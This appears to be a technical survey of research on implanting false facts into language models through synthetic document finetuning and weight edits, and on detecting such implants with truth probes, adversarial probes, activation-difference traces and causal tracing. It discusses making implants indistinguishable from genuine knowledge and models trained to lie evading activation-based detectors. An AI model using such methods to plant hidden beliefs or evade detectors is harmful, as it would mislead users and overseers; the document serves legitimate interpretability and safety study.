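Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes of this kind are unlikely to isolate truth. They trained probes on six or seven sets of simple statements in LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

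Later work showed that better training data can fix the problem with negation. A deeper objection is that the labels rarely separate truth from other properties. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all such true statements are also commonly believed, easy to check online and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detects any of these properties instead of truth would do just as well on the usual tests.

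The objection is especially serious for implants, because SDF makes the 450°F claim commonly asserted in the training data and makes "450" a more likely word after "preheat the oven to". A probe that responded to how often a claim is asserted, or to how likely its wording is, would therefore classify the implanted claim as true whether or not the model treats it as true.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes only detect how likely a text is. For comparison, they trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well where true statements also tend to be likely, as with Spanish translations, where the correlation is 0.95. They did worse than chance where the correlation is negative, as with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability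 of any country, although it makes the statement false. Probes trained on truth still worked on such statements, so they must respond to more than likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge in "The Geometry of Truth" that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

The objection matters less if the question is only whether the two kinds of knowledge look alike, because the model also learned its natural facts from text that repeatedly asserted them. If the probe detects whether a claim was often asserted in training, and it gives the cake claim and the boiling point of water the same score, that is a real internal similarity, but it isn't evidence that the model treats both as true.

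Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that a probe can extract information that the model never uses. Someone could forecast share prices well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong, but those forecasts would not be what the uncle believes. To count as the model's belief, the feature that the probe finds has to affect what the model does.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether Llama 2 13B uses the probe's direction by adding it to the activations of false statements and having the model judge whether they were true. Their best direction scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A direction from the likelihood data scored 0.70, which weakens the evidence that the model uses the truth direction. That score may be so high because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the translations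 they tested on.

When a truth probe classifies an implanted claim as true, a few simple checks can help show what the probe is detecting. One is to run it on negated claims. If "Cakes do not bake at 450°F" also scores as true, the probe is detecting the association between cakes and 450. Another is to train a second probe to separate likely from unlikely text, and discount the original result if this probe classifies the implant as likely. The truth probe may also be detecting what people often assert, and the best test for that is probably a set of popular misconceptions that the model treats as false.

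### How far truth probes carry over

Findings from 2025 and 2026 appear to conflict on how well truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well, particularly to logical transformations of the training statements. But Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single facts about cities failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They also found that when they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

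*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. Its experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model as the standard-probe experiment, and a nearby layer, 33. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four, but failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

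A single probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each. So a general truth direction exists in this model, but a probe trained on one subject may not find it. Ying and colleagues think that general and subject-specific directions coexist, and that an ordinary probe is a mixture of them. This is a reason to train probes for testing implants on several kinds of truth and several formats at once. Otherwise an implanted claim about baking may fail only because the probe relies on something specific to geography.

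They also worked out how to tell whether two probes will behave alike. The ordinary cosine between two directions a and b is a poor guide, because most of the 8,192 dimensions hardly vary. Weighting by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, gives

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

which predicted transfer between datasets almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). The same formula should be useful for checking whether a probe refitted after SDF is still essentially the old one.

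Truth probes may also be less reliable on models trained to say false things. *Did you lie* trained 13 reasoning models to lie and compared them with models prompted to lie. Prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but every activation-based detector did much worse on models trained to lie. Lying differs from having an implanted belief because the liar still believes the opposite of what it says. Even so, a probe's success on prompted models or models that haven't been finetuned is weak evidence that it works on finetuned ones.

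### What a pass or a fail licenses

Suppose the probe still works on natural facts in the finetuned model, and it classifies the implanted claim as true there but not in the original model. This shows that the probe treats the claim the same way as natural truths, at this layer and in this format. It doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because the probe also classifies claims as true when they are only introduced in a prompt. And the probe tests only one direction out of thousands, so another may still distinguish the implant from natural knowledge.

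A fail can be more informative than a pass, but only alongside the true-implant control. If the true implants pass and the false one fails, the false implant lacks a feature that natural truths and true implants share, which is evidence against the claim that it is represented like natural knowledge.

A model may still use a claim that fails the probe. The egregious claims did worst on the probe, but one of them, the inverse-cube law, guided the model's physics answers.

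## Searching for any signal that separates implanted from natural facts

A researcher can use labelled examples of other implants to search for the direction in a model's activations that best distinguishes implanted facts from natural ones, then check whether that direction also identifies implants it wasn't trained on. This is a stricter test than applying a ready-made truth probe.

The ordinary test scores the implant's activation h as w · h + b, with w and b already fixed. The stricter test searches for any w and b that give false implants a negative score and true statements a positive one. To pass the stricter test, an implant must go undetected by every classifier the search considers, rather than by a single fixed one.

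Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always split 60 points into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss. A probe that separates the implants it was trained on may therefore have found no real signal, so it also has to work on a topic that was not in its training data.

### Leaving one topic out

Slocum and colleagues built this safeguard into their adversarial probes. The procedure goes as follows.

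1. Implant some false claims and some true claims in one model, and choose natural facts that none of the training documents cover.
2. For every topic, write statements that agree with the truth and statements that agree with a false version. Label them by their actual truth, so that "Cakes bake at 450°F" counts as false even though the model now asserts it.
3. Run the statements through the model and record the activations at one layer.
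4. Set aside every statement about one topic and fit a linear probe to the rest.
5. Apply the probe to the topic left out.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until each topic has been the one left out.
7. Check the results on the natural facts and the true implants. If the probes get those wrong, their failure to catch a false implant means little.

The labels in step 2 make the probe adversarial. An ordinary truth probe isn't trained on any implants, whereas this one is trained on all the other false implants, labeled as false, and can use anything they have in common. It also matters that the whole topic is left out, because if only some of the cake statements were missing, the probe could learn from the others that "450" is the wrong answer about cakes.

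The true implants serve as the usual control, since a probe that called every claim from a synthetic document false would misclassify them.

### What the adversarial probes found

Slocum and colleagues ran probes on layer 15 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false implants, 20 true implants and 20 untouched facts. They trained each probe on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false implants but missed all of the claims set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five set before it. The researchers describe the missed claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge.

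Nothing the model learned in pretraining contradicts the after-cutoff claims. The true implants also discourage the probe from using traces of SDF training, so there may be no sign of falsity left to find. The probe's misses suggest that SDF can add new information without marking it as false, but they don't show that it can hide a conflict with what the model already knew.

The before-cutoff claims are a better test because some pretraining text contradicts them. Three of the five went undetected, but the sample is very small. If the claims are independent, this result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

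The training was also unusual. The researchers generated 40,000 documents for each of the 40 implanted claims, 1.6 million in all, and left out the ordinary web text they normally mix in, to save computation. Their standard-probe experiment used the larger Llama 3.3 70B, implanted one claim at a time, and included web text. If a claim passed that experiment but failed this one, the different model or training recipe may be part of the reason, along with the stricter test.

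### Removing the true implants

In a second version, Slocum and colleagues trained the probes without the true implants. The probes could now catch a false implant by detecting either that it was false or that it came from recent synthetic text. They caught more of the before-cutoff claims, although two of the five still largely passed as true. All the after-cutoff claims again passed as true.

Some before-cutoff claims look natural only when the probe can't rely on traces of the training. Researchers should include the true implants if they want to know whether the model registers the claim as false, but should probably leave them out if they plan to use implants to test a lie detector, because even a trace of the documents could distort the detector's results.

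Even the second version could miss a trace that SDF leaves on a whole topic, because each topic contributed both true and false statements and the probe had to tell them apart. If SDF marked everything about cake baking as recently learned, "450°F" and "350°F" would both carry the mark, so it would not help the probe distinguish them.

A researcher could look for such a mark by taking only the version of each claim that the model accepts, labeling it "implanted" or "natural", and leaving out topics as before. The training-order probes of Krasheninnikov and colleagues worked well on unseen names, so this design would quite likely detect some implants that the true-or-false design misses.

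### How a search can miss a signal that exists

In the adversarial experiment, each probe tested on a false implant was trained on only 19 others, spread over four levels of plausibility. If after-cutoff implants share a distinctive feature, the probe had only a handful of examples to learn it from.

Repeating the search with 5, 10 and 15 false implants in the training set can show whether it had too few examples. If the detection rate is still rising with 19 implants, more topics would probably expose more of them. Shuffling the labels between topics and refitting the probe many times shows how often a probe detects a left-out topic by luck.

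A linear probe also cannot detect every pattern. Suppose two features of an activation, such as how surprising and how technical a claim sounds, can each be 0 or 1. If implants always have the values (0, 0) or (1, 1) and natural facts always have (0, 1) or (1, 0), no straight line separates the two groups, but checking whether the two values are equal does. A small neural network could learn that rule, but with 60 topics it could also learn many rules that hold only by chance.

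The choice of layer and token also matters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes at every combination of layer and token position in a 16-layer model. The training-order signal was strongest from layer 8 onwards, at the end of the name and at the last token of the question. A search confined to layer 3 could have missed most of it. But trying every combination and reporting the best one exaggerates the result, so the researcher should choose the combination on some topics and report its accuracy on others.

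### Detecting weight edits

Researchers who study mechanistic editing have run similar searches, mostly to detect tampering. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) edited two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones. It made the edits with ROME and MEMIT, as well as MEND and MALMEN, two methods that train a second network to compute the weight changes.

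For each fact, the classifier received the last layer's activation at the end of a question, the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, or both. It combined many small decision trees, so it could learn boundaries that weren't straight. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. As a check, they trained the same classifier on data from the unedited models. It did no better than chance there, so the two sets of facts did not differ noticeably before the edits.

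The table gives the range of F1 scores across the two models and two datasets. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing gives an F1 of about 50.

| Editing method | Activations only | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86–97 | 89–96 |
| MEMIT | 65–80 | 68–87 |
| MEND | 53–60 | 73–82 |
| MALMEN | 49–63 | 65–74 |

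In the MEND and MALMEN rows, a classifier given the activations did little better than chance, while the same type of classifier given the next-token probabilities did much better. A model computes those probabilities from the last layer's activation, so any information they contain about an edit is also in that activation. Someone running an adversarial search who tried only the activations might have wrongly concluded that they contain no information about these edits.

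The ROME signal generalized fairly well. A classifier trained on edits to GPT2-XL scored 96.6 on edits to that model and 95 on edits to an instruction-tuned version of it. When the dataset was also new to the classifier, scores stayed between 83 and 91 for ROME but fell as low as 7 for MALMEN.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* attributes the ROME result to overconfidence, since the edited model gives the new answer an unusually high probability. If that is right, the classifier recognised these claims because of that high probability.

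Later methods look directly at the weights and don't need a list of suspect facts. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, started from the fact that ROME's change Δ to a weight matrix W has a very simple form, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Singular value decomposition splits the edited matrix into a sum of pieces of this form, ordered by size:

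W + Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

A strong edit should dominate the first few pieces. In GPT2-XL, the first piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several pieces. Deleting up to the 15 largest pieces restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. The method doesn't require a copy of the original matrix.

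Youssef and colleagues could also recover the new answer that an edit had implanted. They put an edited matrix into the model, fed in a fixed string of meaningless tokens, and trained one layer to output that answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method recovered the new answer for 91% to 99% of unseen ROME edits, depending on the model. They report that it also works on edits made with other methods, including AlphaEdit.

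Several edits to the same matrix can also stay separable. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to undo chosen edits while largely preserving the others, as long as there aren't too many edits.

These results make it hard to argue that a ROME-style edit is stored like natural knowledge, even when the model answers fluently. They are much weaker evidence about SDF, which makes small changes to many matrices over thousands of training steps instead of one concentrated change to a single matrix.

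### Traces in unrelated text

SDF leaves a different kind of trace, the shift in activations on unrelated text that turned a joke into a cake-baking method. The test in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* runs the original and finetuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computes

δ(j) = average of [h_finetuned(j) − h_original(j)]

at a middle layer, for each of the first five token positions j. Averaging over so many unrelated texts cancels most of what is specific to any one of them and leaves whatever the finetuning added to all of them.

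To read δ, the researchers insert it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating a word, and see which words the model produces. They tested 33 narrowly finetuned models, including 20 with false facts implanted by SDF. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the finetuning topic, depending on the model and the type of training.

They also gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent also saw text that the model generated with δ added to its activations, and could ask the original and finetuned models five questions. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

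Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The traces of narrow training remained readable even when the finetuned model was compared with the pretrained-only checkpoint, which added the effects of chat training to δ. An implanted topic can therefore stand out even to someone who lacks the implanter's exact starting model.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every document in the cake corpus is about baking, so a model can predict the documents slightly better by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they ran the two models side by side and replaced the finetuned activation with

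h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_finetuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

This resets the activation along δ to its original value and leaves the finetuning's other changes in place. All three models tested became worse at predicting the synthetic documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant bias towards baking helped only with the synthetic documents. The third, a Gemma model, became slightly worse at predicting web text, but replacing other directions also disrupted that model.

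If the trace comes from training on a single subject, mixing in other subjects should weaken it. The researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents. Even one web page for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With as many web pages as documents, no agent's average grade exceeded the level for naming the broad topic.

Adding web text affected the implant differently in each model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount removed the measurable trace but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The other two models lost less of the belief, but in Qwen3 1.7B some relevant words remained no matter how much web text the researchers added.

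Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-1.7B with six implants and found a better trade-off. Training on fewer synthetic documents weakened both the trace and the belief. Keeping 8,000 synthetic documents and adding web text weakened the trace and preserved the belief, but required more computation.

These traces show that someone trained the model heavily on baking, but they don't identify the 450°F claim. A model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about baking would presumably show similar traces. A faint δ is also weak evidence that an implant looks natural, because δ is an average over unrelated text and doesn't measure how the model represents the claim when someone asks about cakes.

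### Does a separable implant mean a disbelieved one?

The evidence so far doesn't generally show that a model disbelieves an implanted fact when a probe can distinguish it from natural ones. A probe can also sort natural facts by how recently or how often the model encountered them, but that doesn't imply that the model doubts the recent or rare ones. ROME edits apparently stand out because the model is too confident in them. The adversarial probe may have relied partly on how unsurprising a claim sounds, as a later section on sparse dictionary features explains.

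The Jacobian lens, which targets disbelief more directly, gives a different result from the adversarial probe. Words such as "false" did not become more common in its readings when an SDF model dealt with its own implant, but Sutradhar and Roger found that they did for false facts the model hadn't been trained on. The models could still register falsity but did not seem to do so for the implant. However, counting words is a crude measure, and it might miss other ways a model represents doubt.

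In another test, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted it into the training data to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened the egregious implants but had little effect on the more plausible ones. If even an explicit warning has so little effect, a faint statistical trace of synthetic prose is unlikely to produce disbelief by itself.

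A model could still use a signal that it currently ignores. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had learned two sets of names, one after the other, and finetuned it to report which set a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names left out of the finetuning. The model can therefore access this information, though the researchers say they cannot claim that models use it in normal operation. They also ask whether a model that found one implant could use the signal to find others inserted at the same time.

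A cruder signal appears in a model's answers with no extra training. When Slocum and colleagues asked finetuned models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim, probably because the documents kept describing it as surprising. A model can hold a belief firmly while knowing that other people find it odd. But a model that had read about SDF could infer that its oddest beliefs are the most likely to have been implanted.

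Slocum and colleagues tested whether telling models about SDF would weaken their implanted beliefs. They trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting the false claims, and separately put the post in the prompt of models that already had implants. Neither intervention weakened the beliefs. This is reassuring about the models they tested, but much less so about more capable models or models with an incentive to work out which of their beliefs are false. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently intelligent model could use traces of implantation to infer that a claim is false.

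How much a separating signal matters depends on why someone implanted the claim. If the goal is to test a lie detector, the signal is a problem even if the model doesn't use it, because the detector might. If the goal is to make the model act on the claim, the signal matters only if the model uses it.

A researcher can test for that by resetting the activations along the adversarial probe's direction, much as Minder and colleagues did with δ, and repeating the challenges to the claim. If the model now defends the 450°F claim more firmly, and resetting other directions of similar size makes no difference, the signal was probably contributing to the model's doubt. If the model defends the claim as firmly as before, the difference the probe found had no detectable effect on how the model responded to those challenges.

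## Locating where in the network each fact is retrieved

Besides using probes to compare what the activations contain, researchers can compare how the network retrieves each fact. By this criterion, an implanted fact is like a natural one if both have the same causal locus, meaning that the model retrieves them using the same layers and components at the same tokens.

A part of the network is necessary for a fact if disrupting it stops the model from giving the answer. A set of parts is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when only those parts work normally. Testing both is useful because networks often have more than one way to produce an answer. Disrupting the part that normally retrieves a fact may not change the answer if another part takes over.

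No experiment is needed to show that a claim fails this criterion if it exists only in a system prompt, because the model retrieves it from the prompt's tokens rather than from its weights. Most prompted claims still passed the truth probes, so a claim can pass a probe even when the model doesn't retrieve it from its weights.

### Activation patching

The main tool for finding where a fact is retrieved is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the answer changes. Causal tracing, which ROME-style editing starts with to find a layer, is one version of activation patching. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates causal tracing with a prompt about Seattle.

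1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the activation at layer ℓ and token t with the one saved in step 1, and let the later layers continue from there.
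4. Record how much of the probability comes back, and repeat for every layer and token.

The tracing effect is

effect(ℓ, t) = p(answer | noised subject, h(ℓ, t) restored) − p(answer | noised subject).

Dividing the amount recovered by the whole drop, here 0.922, gives a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Restoring activations tests whether they are enough to bring the answer back. To test whether they are necessary, a researcher copies activations from the noisy run into the clean one. Instead of adding noise, a researcher can also use a second real subject. For example, they can replace activations in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates and see whether the answer changes from "German" to "English".

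### How models recall natural facts

Studies from 2022 and 2023 used such methods to build what became the standard account of factual recall. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises this account as three stages.

1. Early attention layers gather the subject's tokens into the last of them, so the activation at "Merkel" comes to represent Angela Merkel.
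2. Early MLPs add facts about the subject to that activation, such as her nationality and mother tongue. This stage is called enrichment.
3. The prompt's last token, which by now carries information about the relation ("mother tongue"), uses attention to extract the matching attribute.

This account explains why ROME changes an MLP and uses the subject's last token as its key, but it now looks too simple. Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 facts that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B could each complete, and searched for a minimal set of layers that the subject's activation had to pass through. They fed the skipped layers activations from a different subject so that those layers could not supply the answer.

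On average, the subject needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the standard account. But most facts needed several layers, often non-adjacent ones. When the researchers let the search use later layers, they found a second set of layers that worked for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. They don't know whether the models normally use these second sets.

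Natural facts differ in which layers the model needs to retrieve them, and the model may have several routes to a single natural fact, so "the same locus" can't mean one particular layer. An implanted fact that the model retrieves through unusually late layers is suspicious only if the model retrieves few comparable natural facts that way.

### Grafting finetuned weights

Patching overwrites an activation, including everything that earlier layers contributed to it, so a researcher can't tell whether a component looked up the fact that finetuning added or merely passed it along.

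Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by swapping weights instead of activations. They take a model before and after finetuning and combine the two as the text goes through, with a separate choice for each component c and token t:

θ̃_c(t) = θ_c^pre if γ_c(t) = 0, and θ_c^ft if γ_c(t) = 1.

Here θ_c^pre and θ_c^ft are the component's weights before and after finetuning, and γ is a table of zeros and ones that the researcher sets. If γ = 1 only at the last token, for example, the original model processes all the earlier tokens, and the finetuned model processes the last one with everything computed earlier still intact.

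The experiments used four small models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers generated 1,000 synthetic film records for each of three datasets. One had invented films with real actors, another had invented films with invented actors, and the third had real films with shuffled casts, so that Keanu Reeves might star in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. Ten templates turned each record into short articles and question-and-answer pairs, for about 10,000 training examples per dataset.

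The test prompts were sentences like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

| Where the finetuned weights were active | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly as good as the fully finetuned model |
| First actor's name only | Good in some cases, weak in others |
| Last token only | Good in some cases, mainly in Gemma and Llama |
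| Everywhere except those two places | Near zero, like the original model |

The second and third rows correspond to two pathways. In the enrichment pathway, the finetuned weights add the co-star to the activation at the first actor's name, and the original weights can extract it later. In the recall pathway, the original weights process the name, so its activation contains nothing about the new film, and the finetuned weights at the last token look up the co-star from the name alone. The last row shows that the model needs the finetuned weights in at least one of these two places.

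Nief and colleagues then narrowed down the recall pathway by separating knowledge of the task from knowledge of the facts. They used a known limitation called the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on sentences where Tom Cruise comes before Josh Hartnett can't name Cruise when prompted with Hartnett. Such a model has learned the task but not the reversed facts. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers recovered most of the missing recall by giving this model the MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers in a model trained in both directions.

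The shuffled casts are the closest of the three datasets to a false implant, and they gave much the same results as the invented films. This suggests that contradicting an existing fact doesn't force the new one into a different place in the network, though models this small may not have known many of the real casts to begin with.

The pattern also held when the researchers trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each. But each pathway alone did less well in that test, and also when they trained more gently and mixed in ordinary text. SDF usually mixes in ordinary text too, so an SDF implant may well depend on both pathways together.

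### The missing "before" model

Grafting needs a copy of the model that lacks the fact but is otherwise nearly the same. For an implanted fact, this is the model before finetuning. Natural facts normally have no such copy, because an early pretraining checkpoint would lack much more than the fact, including some of the mechanisms for recalling facts at all.

The finding that finetuned facts depend on the subject and the last token resembles the standard account of natural recall, but the two results come from different methods. Earlier work on natural facts found that disabling attention hurt recall more than disabling MLPs did, whereas grafting showed a larger role for MLPs in recalling finetuned facts. Implanted facts might work differently, or the results might differ only because disabling deletes a component while grafting replaces it. Nief and colleagues favour the second explanation.

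Saved pretraining checkpoints are of limited help. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes an experiment that restarted a model's training with attention patterns taken from checkpoints of an earlier run. The attention circuits for recall formed during a plateau, before recall improved. A checkpoint from just before the model could state a fact may therefore already contain much of the circuitry for retrieving it, so the apparent result of a graft would depend on which checkpoint was used.

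In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) come closer to a direct comparison. They finetuned a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-7b on invented facts and tested it on questions that combine an invented fact with a natural one, so the model had to retrieve both kinds of knowledge in a single run.

In the first-hop dataset, the invented fact comes first. The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In the second-hop dataset, the natural fact comes first. The model learns "The mayor of London is John Doe" and has to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Tower Bridge is".

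The researchers scored each MLP and attention head in three ways. R is the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, and a prime marks anything from the finetuned model.

- The informative score is the gain from giving component C its finetuned weights and leaving the rest of the model alone: I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R. It is high where finetuning stored the new fact.
- The downstream score is the gain from giving C the input z′_C it would receive after finetuning, while keeping its original weights: D_C = R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R, where y_C is its output and f_C its computation. It is high for components that process the new fact after retrieval.
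- The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the later layers have their finetuned weights. It is high for components that prepare the query for the new fact.

In the first-hop dataset, early and middle MLPs at John Doe's name held the invented fact, and late layers at the last token retrieved the natural one. In the second-hop dataset, early and middle MLPs at "Tower Bridge" retrieved the natural fact, and late MLPs at the last token held the invented one. The invented fact was therefore in roughly the same region where the model retrieves a natural fact with the same role in the question.

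This is probably the best evidence that finetuned and natural facts can be retrieved in the same part of the network. It is still coarse, because "early and middle layers" covers most of the network, and the new facts and the natural ones were located using different scores. Unlike the cake claim, the invented facts also didn't contradict anything important that the model knew.

To check these locations, Feng and colleagues froze some layers during finetuning. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the options, where 0 is best.

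| Frozen layers | First-hop: fact itself | First-hop: implication | Second-hop: fact itself | Second-hop: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The model learned the fact perfectly whichever group of layers was frozen, so finetuning can store the same fact in several places. But when the early layers were frozen, the model couldn't use the fact as the first step of an inference, and when the late layers were frozen, it struggled to use it as the second. Two implants could therefore produce equally good answers to direct questions and still support different conclusions. For the cake claim, a researcher should also trace a prompt such as "In Celsius, cakes bake at about", which requires the model to recall the implanted temperature and then apply its ordinary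 knowledge of unit conversion.

Feng and colleagues think that pretraining builds this machinery when a model is trained on the implications of facts it already knows. They tested this with made-up relations, in which "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on such facts before their implications, or on both mixed together, could later draw the same kind of conclusion from new facts. Models trained on all the implications first did much worse. On this view, an implanted fact that behaves naturally uses machinery that pretraining built for other facts.

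### The locus can move during training

Further training can also change how a model retrieves facts it already had. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B on updated versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. After each pass, they extracted the 50,000 connections between components that mattered most for naming countries' current heads of state. They compared this circuit with the original model's by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The similarity dropped sharply after the first pass and kept falling.

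Some of that drop may be noise in how the method selects connections. Comparing circuits from two samples of prompts on an unchanged model would show how much. If most of the drop is real, an implanted fact whose circuit doesn't match the original model's circuits may be no more unusual than the natural facts in the same finetuned model. It is fairer to compare the implanted fact with those natural facts.

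The amount of training may also affect where a fact is retrieved. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "deep-to-shallow" pattern in continued pretraining, in which higher layers first learn to retrieve new knowledge and lower layers later enrich their representations of it. If SDF follows the same pattern, an implanted fact could be retrieved in later layers after training on 2,000 documents than after training on 40,000.

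### Edits that suppress the old fact

Mechanistic editing provides the clearest case of a model giving the intended answer through a mechanism unlike natural recall. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied whether ROME and MEMIT edits to unrelated facts depend on the same weights. One such edit makes a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

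To find out, they trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited weight matrix Ŵ. Applying it gives Ŵ ⊙ K, where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, so each zero deletes one weight. They trained the mask to make the original answer more likely than the edited one, to delete few weights, and to keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

For each model and method, they trained a single mask on many edits at once, then applied it to edits of other facts. An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more likely than the new one. The last column gives how often the model's most likely next token matched the unedited model's, which is a stricter measure.

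| Method and model | Weights deleted in the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask only deletes weights, and its training didn't include these facts, so it can't have supplied the original answers. "Radium" must still have been stored somewhere in the edited model. In most cases, then, the edit had suppressed the old fact without replacing it.

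Holmov and colleagues attribute the suppression to "overattention". In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP pushed the model towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as the same layer normally pushes towards a true answer. Later attention layers then contributed much more than usual to the answer, while later MLPs behaved roughly as before. Applying the mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

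This explanation is less certain than the suppression itself. The effect was much smaller in Llama, and a larger contribution from attention doesn't necessarily mean that later layers attend more to the edited subject. They could be attending to it as usual and copying a stronger signal.

The researchers also kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the mechanism is necessary for edits to work. That seems too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded, but edits do seem to usually work through this mechanism.

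These edits are unnatural because edits to unrelated facts all depend on the same small set of weights in one layer. The survival of the old fact is not unusual, since a model that learns from ordinary text that a country has a new president presumably retains the old one too. To confirm that natural facts don't depend on those weights, a researcher could apply the mask to the unedited model and check that it still gives the same answers. The mask's modest effect on the models' ability to predict ordinary text suggests that most answers would stay the same.

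Holmov and colleagues leave AlphaEdit for future work. Researchers could also try the same approach on SDF, although its weight changes are more spread out. They would train one mask on the weight changes from several implants, then test whether it removes an implant it wasn't trained on.

### Where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which is used to locate where a model stores a fact, is almost no help in predicting where an edit to that fact will work.

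They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. They then checked how well two things predicted this score: which layer they had edited, and how strong the tracing effect for that fact was at that layer.

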